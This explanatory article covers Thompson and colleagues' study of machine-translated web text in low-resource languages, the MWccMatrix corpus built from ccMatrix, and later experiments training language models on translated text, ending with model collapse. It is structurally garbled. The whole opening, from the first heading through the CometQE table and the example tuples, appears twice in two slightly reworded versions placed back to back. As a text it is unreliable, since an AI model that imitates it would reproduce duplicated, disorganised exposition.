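# Brian Thompson on machine-translated training data for language models in low-resource languages

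## What did Thompson and colleagues find about web text in low-resource languages?

Brian Thompson, a machine translation researcher at Amazon, now works on training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Machine translation (MT) is translation by software, including older rule-based and statistical systems as well as today's neural networks and language models. Thompson has a doctorate from Johns Hopkins University and has spent years finding, cleaning and scoring translations from the web. For ParaCrawl, a project that gathers translated text from web pages, Thompson wrote Vecalign, a program that matches the sentences in a document with those in its translation. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of sentences.

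Thompson drew press attention with *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), written with Mehak Dhaliwal, Peter Frisch, Tobias Domhan and Marcello Federico. They argued that machine-translated text makes up a large part of the web in low-resource languages, and that much of it is poor. A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. The researchers released a draft in January 2024. The final version, which includes a section on the study's limitations, came out that August in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

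Their worry starts with how much text a language model needs. The models they cite were trained on several hundred billion to a few trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the web has that much text. But the web has far more text in some languages than in others. In *CCMatrix*, Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2021) counted 14.3 billion unique sentences in English, 9 million in Swahili and about 1 million in Malagasy in a large web crawl. Ten million badly translated sentences would be a tiny fraction of the English text but would outnumber all the other sentences in Swahili. Developers who collect monolingual data (text in one language) to train a language model want native text, which people composed in that language, but they can't easily tell how much of what they collect is native.

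Dhaliwal, who worked on the study as an Amazon intern, said in Vice's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine* that the idea came from several colleagues who worked on machine translation and were native speakers of low-resource languages. They had noticed that much of the internet in their languages looked machine-made, and the researchers wanted to find out how widespread this was.

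### Building the corpus

To measure machine translation across billions of sentences, Thompson and colleagues counted how many languages each sentence appears in. A human translator charges for each new language, but software can translate a page into thirty languages about as easily as into one, so a sentence that appears in many languages may be machine-translated. Earlier researchers had looked for machine translation in other ways, and Thompson and colleagues knew of no one who had used the number of languages to detect it.

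Thompson and colleagues started from bitext, pairs of sentences in two languages that translate each other. Schwenk and colleagues, then at Facebook AI, had already extracted a huge collection of it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of scraped web pages. Schwenk's team took 32 snapshots of the archive, from December 2017 to February 2020, and split the pages into sentences. They removed duplicates and any sentence that two language-identification programs assigned to different languages, which left 71 billion sentences. They then used a model called LASER to represent each sentence as a point with 1,024 coordinates, placing sentences with similar meanings close together whatever their language.

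Closeness alone is an unreliable test, because some regions of that space are more crowded than others. Schwenk and colleagues used a ratio instead, the LASER margin score. For a sentence *x* in one language and *y* in another:

$$M(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\sum_{z\in NN_k(x)}\frac{\cos(x,z)}{2k}+\sum_{z\in NN_k(y)}\frac{\cos(y,z)}{2k}}$$

The numerator is the cosine similarity of the two points, which is 1 when they lie in the same direction. The denominator is the average similarity of each sentence to its *k* nearest neighbours in the other language, with *k* = 16. Suppose a pair has a similarity of 0.90. If the neighbours average 0.80, the score is 1.125, which is above the cut-off of 1.06, so the pair counts as a translation. If the neighbours average 0.88, the score is about 1.02 and the pair fails, because *y* matches *x* only slightly better than a dozen other sentences do. The resulting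 collection, ccMatrix, holds 10.9 billion sentence pairs.

To find how many languages a sentence appeared in, Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into translation tuples, groups of sentences in two or more languages that are translations of one another. They went through the pairs from the highest margin score to the lowest. If neither sentence had appeared before, they started a new tuple with the pair. If one had, they added the other to its tuple. If both had, they skipped the pair.

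In their example, the English–Spanish pair ("hello", "hola") starts a tuple. The English–Portuguese pair ("hello", "olá") comes next, and because "hello" is already in the tuple, "olá" is added to make ("hello", "hola", "olá"). A later Spanish–Portuguese pair ("hola", "olá") would add nothing. A sentence's multi-way parallelism is the number of languages in its tuple, here 3, and they call a tuple multi-way parallel if it has at least three languages. Translations of the same sentence can remain split between two tuples if both tuples form before the pair that connects them is processed, so some language counts are probably too low.

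Because the same sentence had appeared in many pairs, merging them reduced 21.7 billion sentences to 7.9 billion unique ones. Removing near-duplicates, which mostly differed in punctuation or capital letters, left 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion tuples, across 90 languages. Thompson and colleagues named the new corpus MWccMatrix, for "multi-way ccMatrix".

### From many languages to machine translation

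Thompson and colleagues report that 9.4% of the unique English sentences in the crawl and 17.5% of the French have a translation, and they describe the share in lower-resource languages as large. Pair counts from Schwenk and colleagues offer rough support for the claim about lower-resource languages. They mined 61.3 million sentence pairs that include Swahili from only 9 million Swahili sentences, almost seven pairs per sentence, while English has about one pair for every five sentences. These ratios don't show what percentage of sentences have a translation, because one sentence can pair with several in the same language. Malagasy, for example, has 1.7 million pairs with English alone, from about 1 million sentences.

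The figure has two limitations. It includes both original sentences and their translations, and Thompson and colleagues do not try to tell them apart. They also could compute the share for only 54 of their 90 languages, because Schwenk and colleagues had published sentence totals only for those. The missing 36 are the smallest languages, where the problem ought to be worst.

Average parallelism, the number of languages in which a translated sentence appears, is 4.0 in the ten highest-resource languages and 8.6 in the ten lowest. The rise comes from sentences that exist in eight or more languages. Some of this gap would exist even without MT. A publisher who pays for only one translation rarely chooses Xhosa, and a text translated into Xhosa, such as scripture or a software menu, has usually been translated into French and Spanish too. Dhaliwal made a related point to Vice: a sentence is more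 likely to have a translation in French than in a low-resource language simply because there is so much more French. Mass MT would therefore produce high parallelism in small languages, but so, to some degree, would careful human translation of a few important texts. The ten lowest-resource languages are also all among the 36 without totals, so the study shows how widely their translated text has spread but not what share of all their text it makes up.

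Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring translation quality. Thompson and colleagues used quality estimation, which automatically scores a translation against its source text, without a human translation for comparison. They ran a model called CometQE on random samples of a million sentence pairs for each of eight translation directions.

| Languages in the tuple | Share of all tuples | Share of all sentences | Average CometQE score |
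|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 |

The score falls with each increase in the number of languages, in every translation direction. From two languages to eight or more, the drop ranges from 3.3 points (Japanese to English) to 8.8 (Chinese to English). Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that MT becomes more common as the number of languages grows. Free MT has been online since late 1997, and web pages still carry the output of whatever system their owners used at the time, so much of that output is bad by present standards.

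Some of the tuples that Thompson and colleagues posted with their code, in Amazon Science's *MWccMatrix*, make this easy to believe. In one six-language tuple about dangerous drugs, the Dutch sentence is normal and names alcohol and nicotine. The English, German, Chinese, Norwegian and Korean versions are missing the word for alcohol and have a dash in its place, followed by "and tobacco". Five human translators are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is a clear example of what linguists call translationese, the features of wording and grammar that mark a text as translated. But MT also appears in small tuples. In a two-language example, a character speaks in English of the year "our Order was founded", and the Chinese version uses the word for a purchase order. The two-language row of the table therefore includes some MT, and the true gap between human translation and MT may be wider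 than 6.2 points.

Mining errors can also produce low scores. A seven-language tuple on the same page includes the English "My goal became to simply sit" and a Japanese sentence that means roughly "Teacher, let's at least sit down." Neither is a translation of the other. CometQE would presumably give such a pair a low score, but that would have nothing to do with MT. Large tuples are more prone to these mismatches because a new sentence has to match only one member to join. However, sentences in large tuples tend to have higher margin scores, and mismatches would tend to lower those scores (though LASER also scores MT higher than human translation). Mismatches probably account for some of the drop, but I would be surprised if they accounted for most of it.

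## What did Thompson and colleagues find about web text in low-resource languages?

Brian Thompson is a machine translation researcher at Amazon. Machine translation (MT) is translation by software. Earlier systems used rules or statistics, and today's use neural networks and language models. Thompson earned a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University and has spent years finding, cleaning and scoring translations from the web. That work includes Vecalign, a program that matches the sentences of a document to those of its translation, in time proportional to the number of sentences. Thompson wrote it for ParaCrawl, a project that gathers translated text from web pages. At Amazon, Thompson now works on training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

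Thompson drew press attention with *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), written with Mehak Dhaliwal, Peter Frisch, Tobias Domhan and Marcello Federico. They argued that machine-translated text makes up a large part of the web in low-resource languages, and that much of it is poor. A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. They released a draft in January 2024 and published the final version, which includes a section on the study's limitations, that August in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

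Thompson and colleagues are worried partly because language models need so much text. The models they cite trained on several hundred billion to a few trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and only the web holds that much. *CCMatrix* (Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues, 2021) counted the unique sentences in a large web crawl and found 14.3 billion in English, 9 million in Swahili and about 1 million in Malagasy. If ten million badly translated sentences were added to each language, they would make up less than 0.1% of the English sentences but more than half of the Swahili ones. A developer who collects monolingual data (text in one language, for training a language model) wants native text, which people composed in that language, but can't easily tell how much of the collected text is native.

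Dhaliwal, who worked on the study as an Amazon intern, described how it began in Vice's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*. Several colleagues who worked on machine translation and were native speakers of low-resource languages had noticed that much of the internet in their languages looked machine-made. The researchers wanted to find out how widespread this was.

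### Building the corpus

To look for machine translation (MT) across billions of sentences, Thompson and colleagues counted how many languages each sentence appeared in. Human translators charge for each additional language, but software can translate a page into thirty languages about as easily as into one, so a sentence that appears in many languages may have been machine translated. Earlier researchers had looked for MT in other ways, and Thompson and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the number of languages to detect it.

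Thompson and colleagues started from bitext, pairs of sentences in two languages that translate each other. Schwenk and colleagues, then at Facebook AI, had already extracted a huge collection of it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of scraped web pages. Schwenk's team used 32 snapshots of the archive, from December 2017 to February 2020. They split the pages into sentences, removed duplicates, and dropped any sentence if two automatic identifiers disagreed about its language. That left 71 billion unique sentences. A model called LASER then converted each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar lists, whatever their language.

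Closeness alone is an unreliable test, because some regions of that space are more crowded than others. Schwenk and colleagues used a ratio instead, the LASER margin score. For a sentence *x* in one language and *y* in another:

$$M(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\sum_{z\in NN_k(x)}\frac{\cos(x,z)}{2k}+\sum_{z\in NN_k(y)}\frac{\cos(y,z)}{2k}}$$

The numerator is the cosine similarity of the two points, which is 1 when they lie in the same direction. The denominator is the average similarity of each sentence to its *k* nearest neighbours in the other language; Schwenk and colleagues set *k* to 16. If a pair has a similarity of 0.90 and the neighbours average 0.80, the score is 1.125, which is above the cut-off of 1.06, so the pair counts as a translation. If the neighbours average 0.88, the score is about 1.02 and the pair fails, because *y* is hardly a better match for *x* than the neighbouring sentences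 are. The resulting collection, ccMatrix, holds 10.9 billion sentence pairs.

A list of pairs does not show how many languages a sentence appears in, so Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into translation tuples, groups of sentences in two or more languages that are translations of one another. They went through the pairs from the highest margin score to the lowest. If neither sentence had come up before, the pair started a new tuple. If only one had, the other was added to its tuple. If both had, the tuples stayed the same.

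In Thompson and colleagues' example, the English–Spanish pair ("hello", "hola") starts a tuple. The next pair, English–Portuguese ("hello", "olá"), shares "hello" with that tuple, so "olá" is added to make ("hello", "hola", "olá"). A later Spanish–Portuguese pair ("hola", "olá") would add nothing. A sentence's multi-way parallelism is the number of languages in its tuple, here 3, and they call a tuple multi-way parallel if it has at least three languages. If two tuples form separately before the pair that connects them is processed, the rule can leave them separate, so some language counts are probably too low.

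Merging the pairs reduced their 21.7 billion sentences to 7.9 billion unique ones, since the same sentence had appeared in many pairs. Removing near-duplicates, which mostly differed in punctuation or capital letters, left 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion tuples, across 90 languages. Thompson and colleagues named the new corpus MWccMatrix, for "Multi-Way ccMatrix".

### From many languages to machine translation

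Thompson and colleagues report that 9.4% of the unique English sentences in the crawl and 17.5% of the French have a translation, and they describe the share in lower-resource languages as a large fraction. Pair counts from Schwenk and colleagues allow a rough check on the claim about lower-resource languages. Schwenk and colleagues mined 61.3 million pairs containing a Swahili sentence from only 9 million Swahili sentences, almost seven pairs for each, while English has about one pair for every five sentences. These ratios don't show what percentage of sentences have a translation, because one sentence can pair with several in the same language (Malagasy has 1.7 million pairs with English alone, from about 1 million sentences), but they also suggest that translations are more common in lower-resource languages.

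The figure has two limitations. It includes both original sentences and their translations, which Thompson and colleagues do not try to tell apart. They also could compute it for only 54 of their 90 languages, leaving out the 36 smallest, because Schwenk and colleagues had not published sentence totals for the rest.

Average parallelism, the number of languages in which a translated sentence appears, is 4.0 in the ten highest-resource languages and 8.6 in the ten lowest. The rise comes from sentences that exist in eight languages or more. Some of this gap would exist even without MT. Publishers who pay for only one translation rarely choose Xhosa, so a text translated into Xhosa, whether scripture or a software menu, has usually been translated into French and Spanish too. Dhaliwal told Vice that a sentence is likelier to have a translation in French than in a low-resource language simply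 because there is so much more French. Mass MT would therefore produce high parallelism in small languages, but so, to some degree, would careful human translation of a few important texts. The ten lowest-resource languages are also all among the 36 without totals, so Thompson and colleagues know how widely the translated text in these languages has spread but not what share of all the text it makes up.

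Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring translation quality. Thompson and colleagues used CometQE, a quality estimation model, which scores a translation against its source text without needing a human translation for comparison. They ran it on random samples of a million sentence pairs in eight translation directions.

| Languages in the tuple | Share of all tuples | Share of all sentences | Average CometQE score |
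|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 |

The score falls with each step up in the number of languages, in every translation direction. From two languages to eight or more, the drop ranges from 3.3 points (Japanese to English) to 8.8 (Chinese to English). Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that MT becomes more common as the number of languages grows. Free MT has been online since late 1997, and web pages still carry the output of whatever system their owners used at the time, so a lot of it is poor by present standards.

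Some of the tuples that Thompson and colleagues posted with their code, in Amazon Science's *MWccMatrix*, support this. In a six-language tuple about dangerous drugs, the Dutch sentence is normal and names alcohol and nicotine. In the English, German, Chinese, Norwegian and Korean versions, a dash replaces the word for alcohol and is followed by "and tobacco". Five human translators would be unlikely to make the same mistake. But MT also appears in small tuples. In a two-language example, a character mentions the year "our Order was founded", and the Chinese version uses the word for a purchase order. The two-language row of the table therefore includes some MT, so the true gap between human translation and MT may be wider than 6.2 points.

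The same page also shows that mining can mismatch sentences, which could lower scores for reasons unrelated to MT. A seven-language tuple begins with the English "My goal became to simply sit," but its Japanese member means roughly "Teacher, let's at least sit down." Neither looks like a translation of the other, and CometQE would presumably give the pair a low score. Large tuples leave more room for such mismatches because a new sentence has to match only one member to join. However, sentences in large tuples tend to have higher margin scores, whereas many mismatches would be expected to lower them (though LASER also scores MT higher than human translation, which may account for some of this). Mismatches probably explain some of the drop in quality scores, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

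Topic could also affect the scores, since the sentences translated into many languages differ in topic from the rest. CometQE was trained on human ratings from WMT, an annual MT competition, and scorers of this kind are less accurate on other sorts of text. Sentence length is a less likely explanation. Highly parallel English sentences are shorter, about 60 characters compared with 104, but Thompson and colleagues found that in human ratings, long sentences get worse translations. The drop in scores also remained when they compared sentences of similar length.

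The biggest gap is that Thompson and colleagues scored no translations into a low-resource language. All eight directions they scored run between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, which they sensibly chose because CometQE had been trained on them. Applying the findings to Swahili or Xhosa is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one. If software produced the German sentence in a ten-language tuple, probably nobody paid a translator for the Swahili one.

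From here, Thompson and colleagues reach their conclusion in two steps. Most translations in lower-resource languages are multi-way parallel, so most of them are probably MT. And since a large fraction of all sentences in those languages have a translation, a large fraction of the whole web in those languages is probably MT. The first step goes a little beyond the evidence. "Multi-way parallel" starts at three languages, where the average score has dropped by only 1.8 points, while the good evidence of MT concerns tuples of eight or more. They also don't estimate what percentage is MT for any language.

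Some support comes from outside the corpus. The ParaCrawl team told Thompson and colleagues privately that, in low-resource languages supported by popular MT systems, it uses simple rules to remove pages with common translation plug-ins, and that these rules filter out most of the bitext it scrapes. This evidence is second-hand and comes without numbers, but it directly concerns the languages in question, does not depend on CometQE, and agrees with what Dhaliwal's colleagues had seen themselves.

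Other errors could bias the results in either direction. Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations, so the archive may contain too many translations, though combining 32 snapshots should reduce this. LASER misses more translations in low-resource languages, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. Automatic language identification is also least accurate in these languages.

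The 90 languages are among the most common on the web, and MT mostly exists for them. Thompson and colleagues do not expect their findings to hold for the thousands of smaller languages that have no MT system. The crawl also ended in February 2020, more than two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, so any machine-generated text in it came from an older generation of software.

### The 57% figure

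Thompson and colleagues found that 57.1% of the sentences in their corpus, 3.63 billion out of 6.38 billion, were multi-way parallel, meaning they belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. Many readers know the study only for the claim that 57% of the internet is AI-generated, which Thompson and colleagues never made. Their corpus contains only sentences matched with a translation, and only 7.9 billion of the 71 billion unique sentences in the crawl, about 11%, had one. The multi-way parallel sentences make up roughly 5 or 6% of the whole crawl, and not all of them are machine-translated, since they include originals and human translations.

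Others misreported the 57.1% figure in several ways. Vice reported that over half of the sentences on the web had been translated into two or more languages, though the figure covers only the corpus that Thompson and colleagues studied. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* made the same mistake and added AI-generated content, which the study did not measure. In EDUCAUSE Review's *The Machine-Translated Web* (2024), A. G. Elrod identified the corpus correctly but attributed all 57.1% to AI translation. An excerpt from Futurism in beSpacific's *Huge Proportion of Internet Is AI-Generated Slime, Researchers Find* referred to large language models, but the dates of the crawl make their involvement very unlikely. A forum post also repeated that 57% of internet content is AI-generated translation, even though its author had read the paper to check the headline.

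Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured AI writing, as opposed to translation, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages sampled in July 2026.

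## Does training on machine-translated text make a language model worse?

Thompson and colleagues expect training on machine-translated text to make a model worse, for two reasons. First, machine translation is less accurate than human translation and less fluent, especially across sentences, and they warn that training on it "could produce less fluent models with more hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). Second, they argue that the pages people translate in bulk are low quality in the original language, so even a perfect translation would make poor training data.

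They trained no language model to check either claim, so both are predictions. They did examine the content, though.

### What gets translated into many languages

Sentences that appear in many languages tend to be short. In English, the average length falls from 103.7 characters for sentences found in two languages to 59.9 for those found in eight or more. German, French, Japanese and Chinese sentences also get shorter, though the Japanese ones only slightly (from 25.2 characters to 22.3).

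They are also more predictable. Thompson and colleagues measured this in English with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using perplexity. For a sentence of *N* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Short sentences usually have higher perplexity because the model has little context for the first few words, so Thompson and colleagues compared sentences of similar length. Median perplexity still fell as the number of languages rose. Low perplexity is consistent with text full of stock phrases, but clear, well-edited prose can be predictable too.

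Professional linguists sorted 10,000 random English sentences into 20 topics. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that exist in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. From the first group to the second, news fell from 12.2% to 9.5%, business and finance from 10.6% to 6.6%, and law and government from 7.2% to 4.8%. Religion rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, perhaps because people have translated scripture into so many languages.

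Thompson and colleagues then took 100 Conversation and Opinion sentences from the most widely translated group. Most were five to ten words long and hard to characterize, so the researchers searched the web for them. The vast majority came from articles that took little expertise or effort to write, on subjects like six tips for new boat owners or deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation, which suggests that the articles were written in English and then machine-translated.

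Thompson and colleagues think the purpose was probably to earn advertising revenue from both the English articles and the translations. This is conjecture, as they present no evidence about who ran the sites or how the sites made money.

The sample was also small and covered one topic in one language, and the researchers say more work is needed to see whether the finding generalizes. The topic counts may also be unreliable, because short sentences are hard to classify without context. Linguists may have put many of them under Conversation and Opinion by default. Since widely translated sentences are shorter, some of the rise could come from length alone. The web search is better evidence because it led to whole articles.

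### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which would be to train one model on a full web crawl in a language such as Swahili, train another on the same crawl without the machine-translated text, and compare them. In November 2026, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen still described the damage to training data as potential in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*. They tested ways of detecting machine translation in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans, but did not train a language model with and without machine-translated text. The experiment may be difficult partly because removing this text from a crawl requires a reliable way to find it.

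Researchers have instead translated large amounts of English on purpose and trained models on the translations. These experiments mostly test the effect of translation, because they usually start from good English pages.

### Task scores hold up well

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, translated English web pages, books and Wikipedia articles into Indonesian and Tamil. They trained models with the GPT-2 design in three sizes, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some models saw only native text, 4.3 billion tokens in Indonesian or 5 billion in Tamil. Others saw only translated text, 2.9 billion or 4.8 billion tokens. A third group started with the translated text and then continued on a smaller amount of native text, 1 billion tokens in Indonesian and 2.5 billion in Tamil. The largest models scored as follows:

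| Test (accuracy, %) | Native text only | Translated text only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Tamil inference | 43.4 | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Indonesian toxicity detection | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

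The grammar test compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, so guessing would score 50%. On sentiment and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the models trained only on translated text did about as well as those trained on native text, or better. Velasco and Roque gave every model translated practice examples for these two tasks, which may have favoured the models already trained on translated text, although the final tests were in native text.

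They also measured how well the models predicted 200 million tokens of native text. Models trained first on translated text and then on native text did better than models trained on the same amount of native text alone. In Tamil, the models that started with translated text also did better than models trained on 5 billion native tokens, which was twice as much native text, though the models that started with translated text had seen more text in total.

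The Tamil results count against the prediction because starting with machine-translated text helped these models even though the translations were bad. The English–Tamil system scored 4.6 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, while the English–Indonesian system scored 38.7. BLEU tends to underrate translations into languages like Tamil, whose words take many endings, but 4.6 is still very low.

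Larger experiments also produced good task scores. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of English pages into nine languages, one sentence at a time, with an open translation model, NLLB-200. An automatic filter had picked the pages for their educational value. The resulting corpus, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens including the English. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion of those tokens, averaged 44.4% on reasoning and understanding tests in Swahili, compared with 40.2% for Google's Gemma, which has twice as many parameters. In Welsh, the translated-data model scored 38.7%, compared with 37.1% for BritLLM, a 3-billion-parameter model that supports Welsh.

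In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or ordinary web text in the target language. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text scored about 15% higher. They matched the final score of the models trained on ordinary web text after only 28 billion tokens.

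However, Idahl and colleagues point out that the gain may come entirely from the higher quality of the English source pages. Many of the tests are also translations from English, which may favour a model trained on translated English. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models tuned on translated examples do well on translated tests but less well on tests written in the target language. Idahl and colleagues also did not test the lowest-resource languages in their corpus, where developers would need translated text most.

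### Fluency suffers more

A model can choose the right answer to a science question and still write unnatural French. Wang and colleagues' model averaged 65.1% on a test of French grammar and vocabulary, while the seven models they compared it with scored between 72% and 79%. Its score rose to 74.8% after they trained it on about 90 billion more tokens. Half of those tokens were ordinary web text, which made up less than 3% of the model's total training data.

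In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) tested the effect on language more directly by training small models, with 125 million parameters, on English that a modern language model had translated from 24 other languages, and comparing them with models trained on the same amount of native English. The models trained on translations all had higher (worse) perplexity than the native model. With a gigabyte of training text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on English web pages, against 21.0 for the best translated one. That test favoured the native model, which had trained on pages from the same collection, but it also led on news articles, 11.8 to 13.3. On grammar, the two kinds of model scored similarly after 100 megabytes of text, but the native model led all the others after a gigabyte.

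Kunz's translations were into English, where MT is usually strongest, so the effect could be larger in a language like Swahili. The translated pages also differed in content from the native ones, and Kunz doesn't fully separate the effect of translation from the effect of content.

Fluency is hard to score automatically, and Idahl and colleagues got mixed results. A language model used as a judge rated models trained on translated text at least as fluent as those trained on native text. In blind comparisons, people more often preferred the model trained on native text in five of six languages. The exception was Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards, where they more often preferred the other model. But people made only 482 judgments, half of them for Swedish.

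*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The researchers trained two versions of an 11-billion-parameter model that had already learned Norwegian. One version trained on English answers that a strong MT system had translated into Norwegian. The other practised on its own Norwegian answers, which a second model scored. Five native speakers of Norwegian then compared the two versions' responses to 100 prompts. They preferred the version that had never trained on translated answers 67.5% of the time, with ties counted as half, though they found about a third of the pairs equally fluent.

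Since the training methods differed as well as the data, a smaller comparison within the study is more informative. Before the practice stage, Samuel and colleagues trained the model briefly on 1,000 example conversations. Its final fluency score was 94.2 when the conversations were in English and 91.0 when the same conversations were translated into Norwegian. The scores came from an automatic system that they had trained, in part, to mark down text translated into English and back. This scorer agreed with the native speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. The drop with translated conversations is small, and going over the English examples four times instead of once also lowered the score, to 92.8. Still, 1,000 examples is very little text to have any visible effect on a model this size.

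Kunz found a similar loss in Swedish in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (2026). Models fine-tuned on translated text quickly lost fluency they had taken a long time to acquire. But post-training strongly influences how a model writes, so these results may overstate the effect of the same amount of MT in a web crawl, where it would be mixed with billions of other sentences early in training.

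### Local knowledge does not come with the translation

A fluent translation of an American web page still covers what its American author thought worth writing about. Idahl and colleagues tested the effect of this with four Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. The two trained on native text did better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster. Later in training, the models trained on translated text did better on Norwegian adaptations of two common English tests. Which text looks better therefore depends a good deal on whether the test originated in Norway or was adapted from English.

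Wang and colleagues also found a gap in Indonesian on COPAL-ID, a test of everyday cause and effect in Indonesian culture that native speakers wrote from scratch. Each question has two possible answers, and the model trained on translated text scored 48.8%, no better than guessing. After the extra training with ordinary web text, it scored 57.6%, above every general multilingual model in the comparison but below two models built for Southeast Asian languages.

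The toxicity scores in Velasco and Roque's experiment may have a similar cause, since what counts as an insult depends on culture. Indonesian models trained only on translated text did worse than those trained on native text at every model size. Adding some native text at the end of training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

All of this can happen even when the translation is good. It would also affect machine-translated text collected from the web by accident if, as Thompson and colleagues suspect, much of that text was originally written in English.

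### Deliberate and accidental translation

The experiments with good task scores used very different text from what Thompson and colleagues describe. For *KletterMix*, for example, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026), who cite Thompson's findings as a warning, translated a carefully selected English collection into 725 billion tokens of German. They translated each document whole where they could. For longer documents, they gave the software the end of the preceding German passage to keep the wording consistent. They then scored a sample of the translations for quality and used those scores to train a model that could rate the whole corpus with less computation. Models trained on the result did better on German tests than models trained on established German corpora.

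A site owner who put boating tips through free translation software in 2012 did none of this, and several results suggest that the difference matters. When Samuel and colleagues trained their Norwegian model on translations from five different systems, its fluency score ranged from 85.7 with the largest system, a recent one, to 68.2 with a small traditional one. In Kunz's experiment, models tended to have lower perplexity in the languages that the MT system translated better. The correlation was strong, between −0.80 and −0.86, but translation quality did not predict grammar scores.

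Standard tests can miss differences in the quality of translated training data. Idahl and colleagues trained Swedish models on the output of three machine translation systems. The models scored almost the same on standard tests, even though human raters had found clear differences between the translations.

Velasco and Roque also used a language model to rewrite their English text in shorter sentences and plainer words before translating it, which cut the number of different words from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. Models trained on the simplified version were worse at predicting native text, in both languages and at all three model sizes. Task scores usually changed by only a point or two, in either direction. Text that appears in many languages on the web is also short and predictable, so the results give some support to the worry about content. But the rewriting was meant to keep the information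 in the original pages, while Thompson and colleagues complain that many mass-translated articles contain little worth knowing.

The comparisons may also slightly favor translated text. The "native" data is often mostly ordinary web pages, which may unintentionally include machine-translated text. If so, clean native text would have a larger advantage than these studies report.

However, a developer working in a low-resource language may not have enough clean native text to train on. The Swahili and Welsh scores suggest that translated text can be much better than almost no text, and the Tamil results suggest that this can be true even of poor translations. Removing every machine-translated page from a small crawl could therefore do more harm than good if too little text is left.

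In these experiments, training on translated text first and native text afterwards worked best. To do this, a developer has to tell the two apart, but in a web crawl, accidental machine translation is mixed in with the native text.

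## Is this a case of model collapse?

All of these experiments trained models on translated text only once. A larger worry is model collapse, in which a model's output goes back onto the web, developers collect it to train the next model, and each generation turns out worse than the last. Thompson and colleagues do not use the term or discuss the research on it. Other people connected their work to model collapse, and Thompson's co-author Dhaliwal came close to doing so.

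Dhaliwal told The Atlantic that developers were "already training the model on incorrect data" and that the model then tends to produce even more of it. In the same article, *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* (Wong, 2024), the journalist Matteo Wong added that future models could train on that output and get steadily worse in thousands of languages. In Techdirt's *Research Suggests A Large Proportion Of Web Material…*, Glyn Moody linked the study to research on model collapse and expected the problem to be more serious in languages with less text online. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Politico that the findings were unlikely to lead to collapse, but that AI companies needed to deal with the language problem.

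### How repeated training loses information

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation of models produces data that pollutes the next generation's training set. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

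They name three causes of model collapse: a training set is a finite sample, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure is imperfect. The finite sample matters most. Suppose a rare verb form appears, on average, once in each generation's training text. By chance, it will be missing from more than a third of such texts. A model trained on a text without the form can't produce it, so if the next model is trained only on this one's output, the form is lost permanently.

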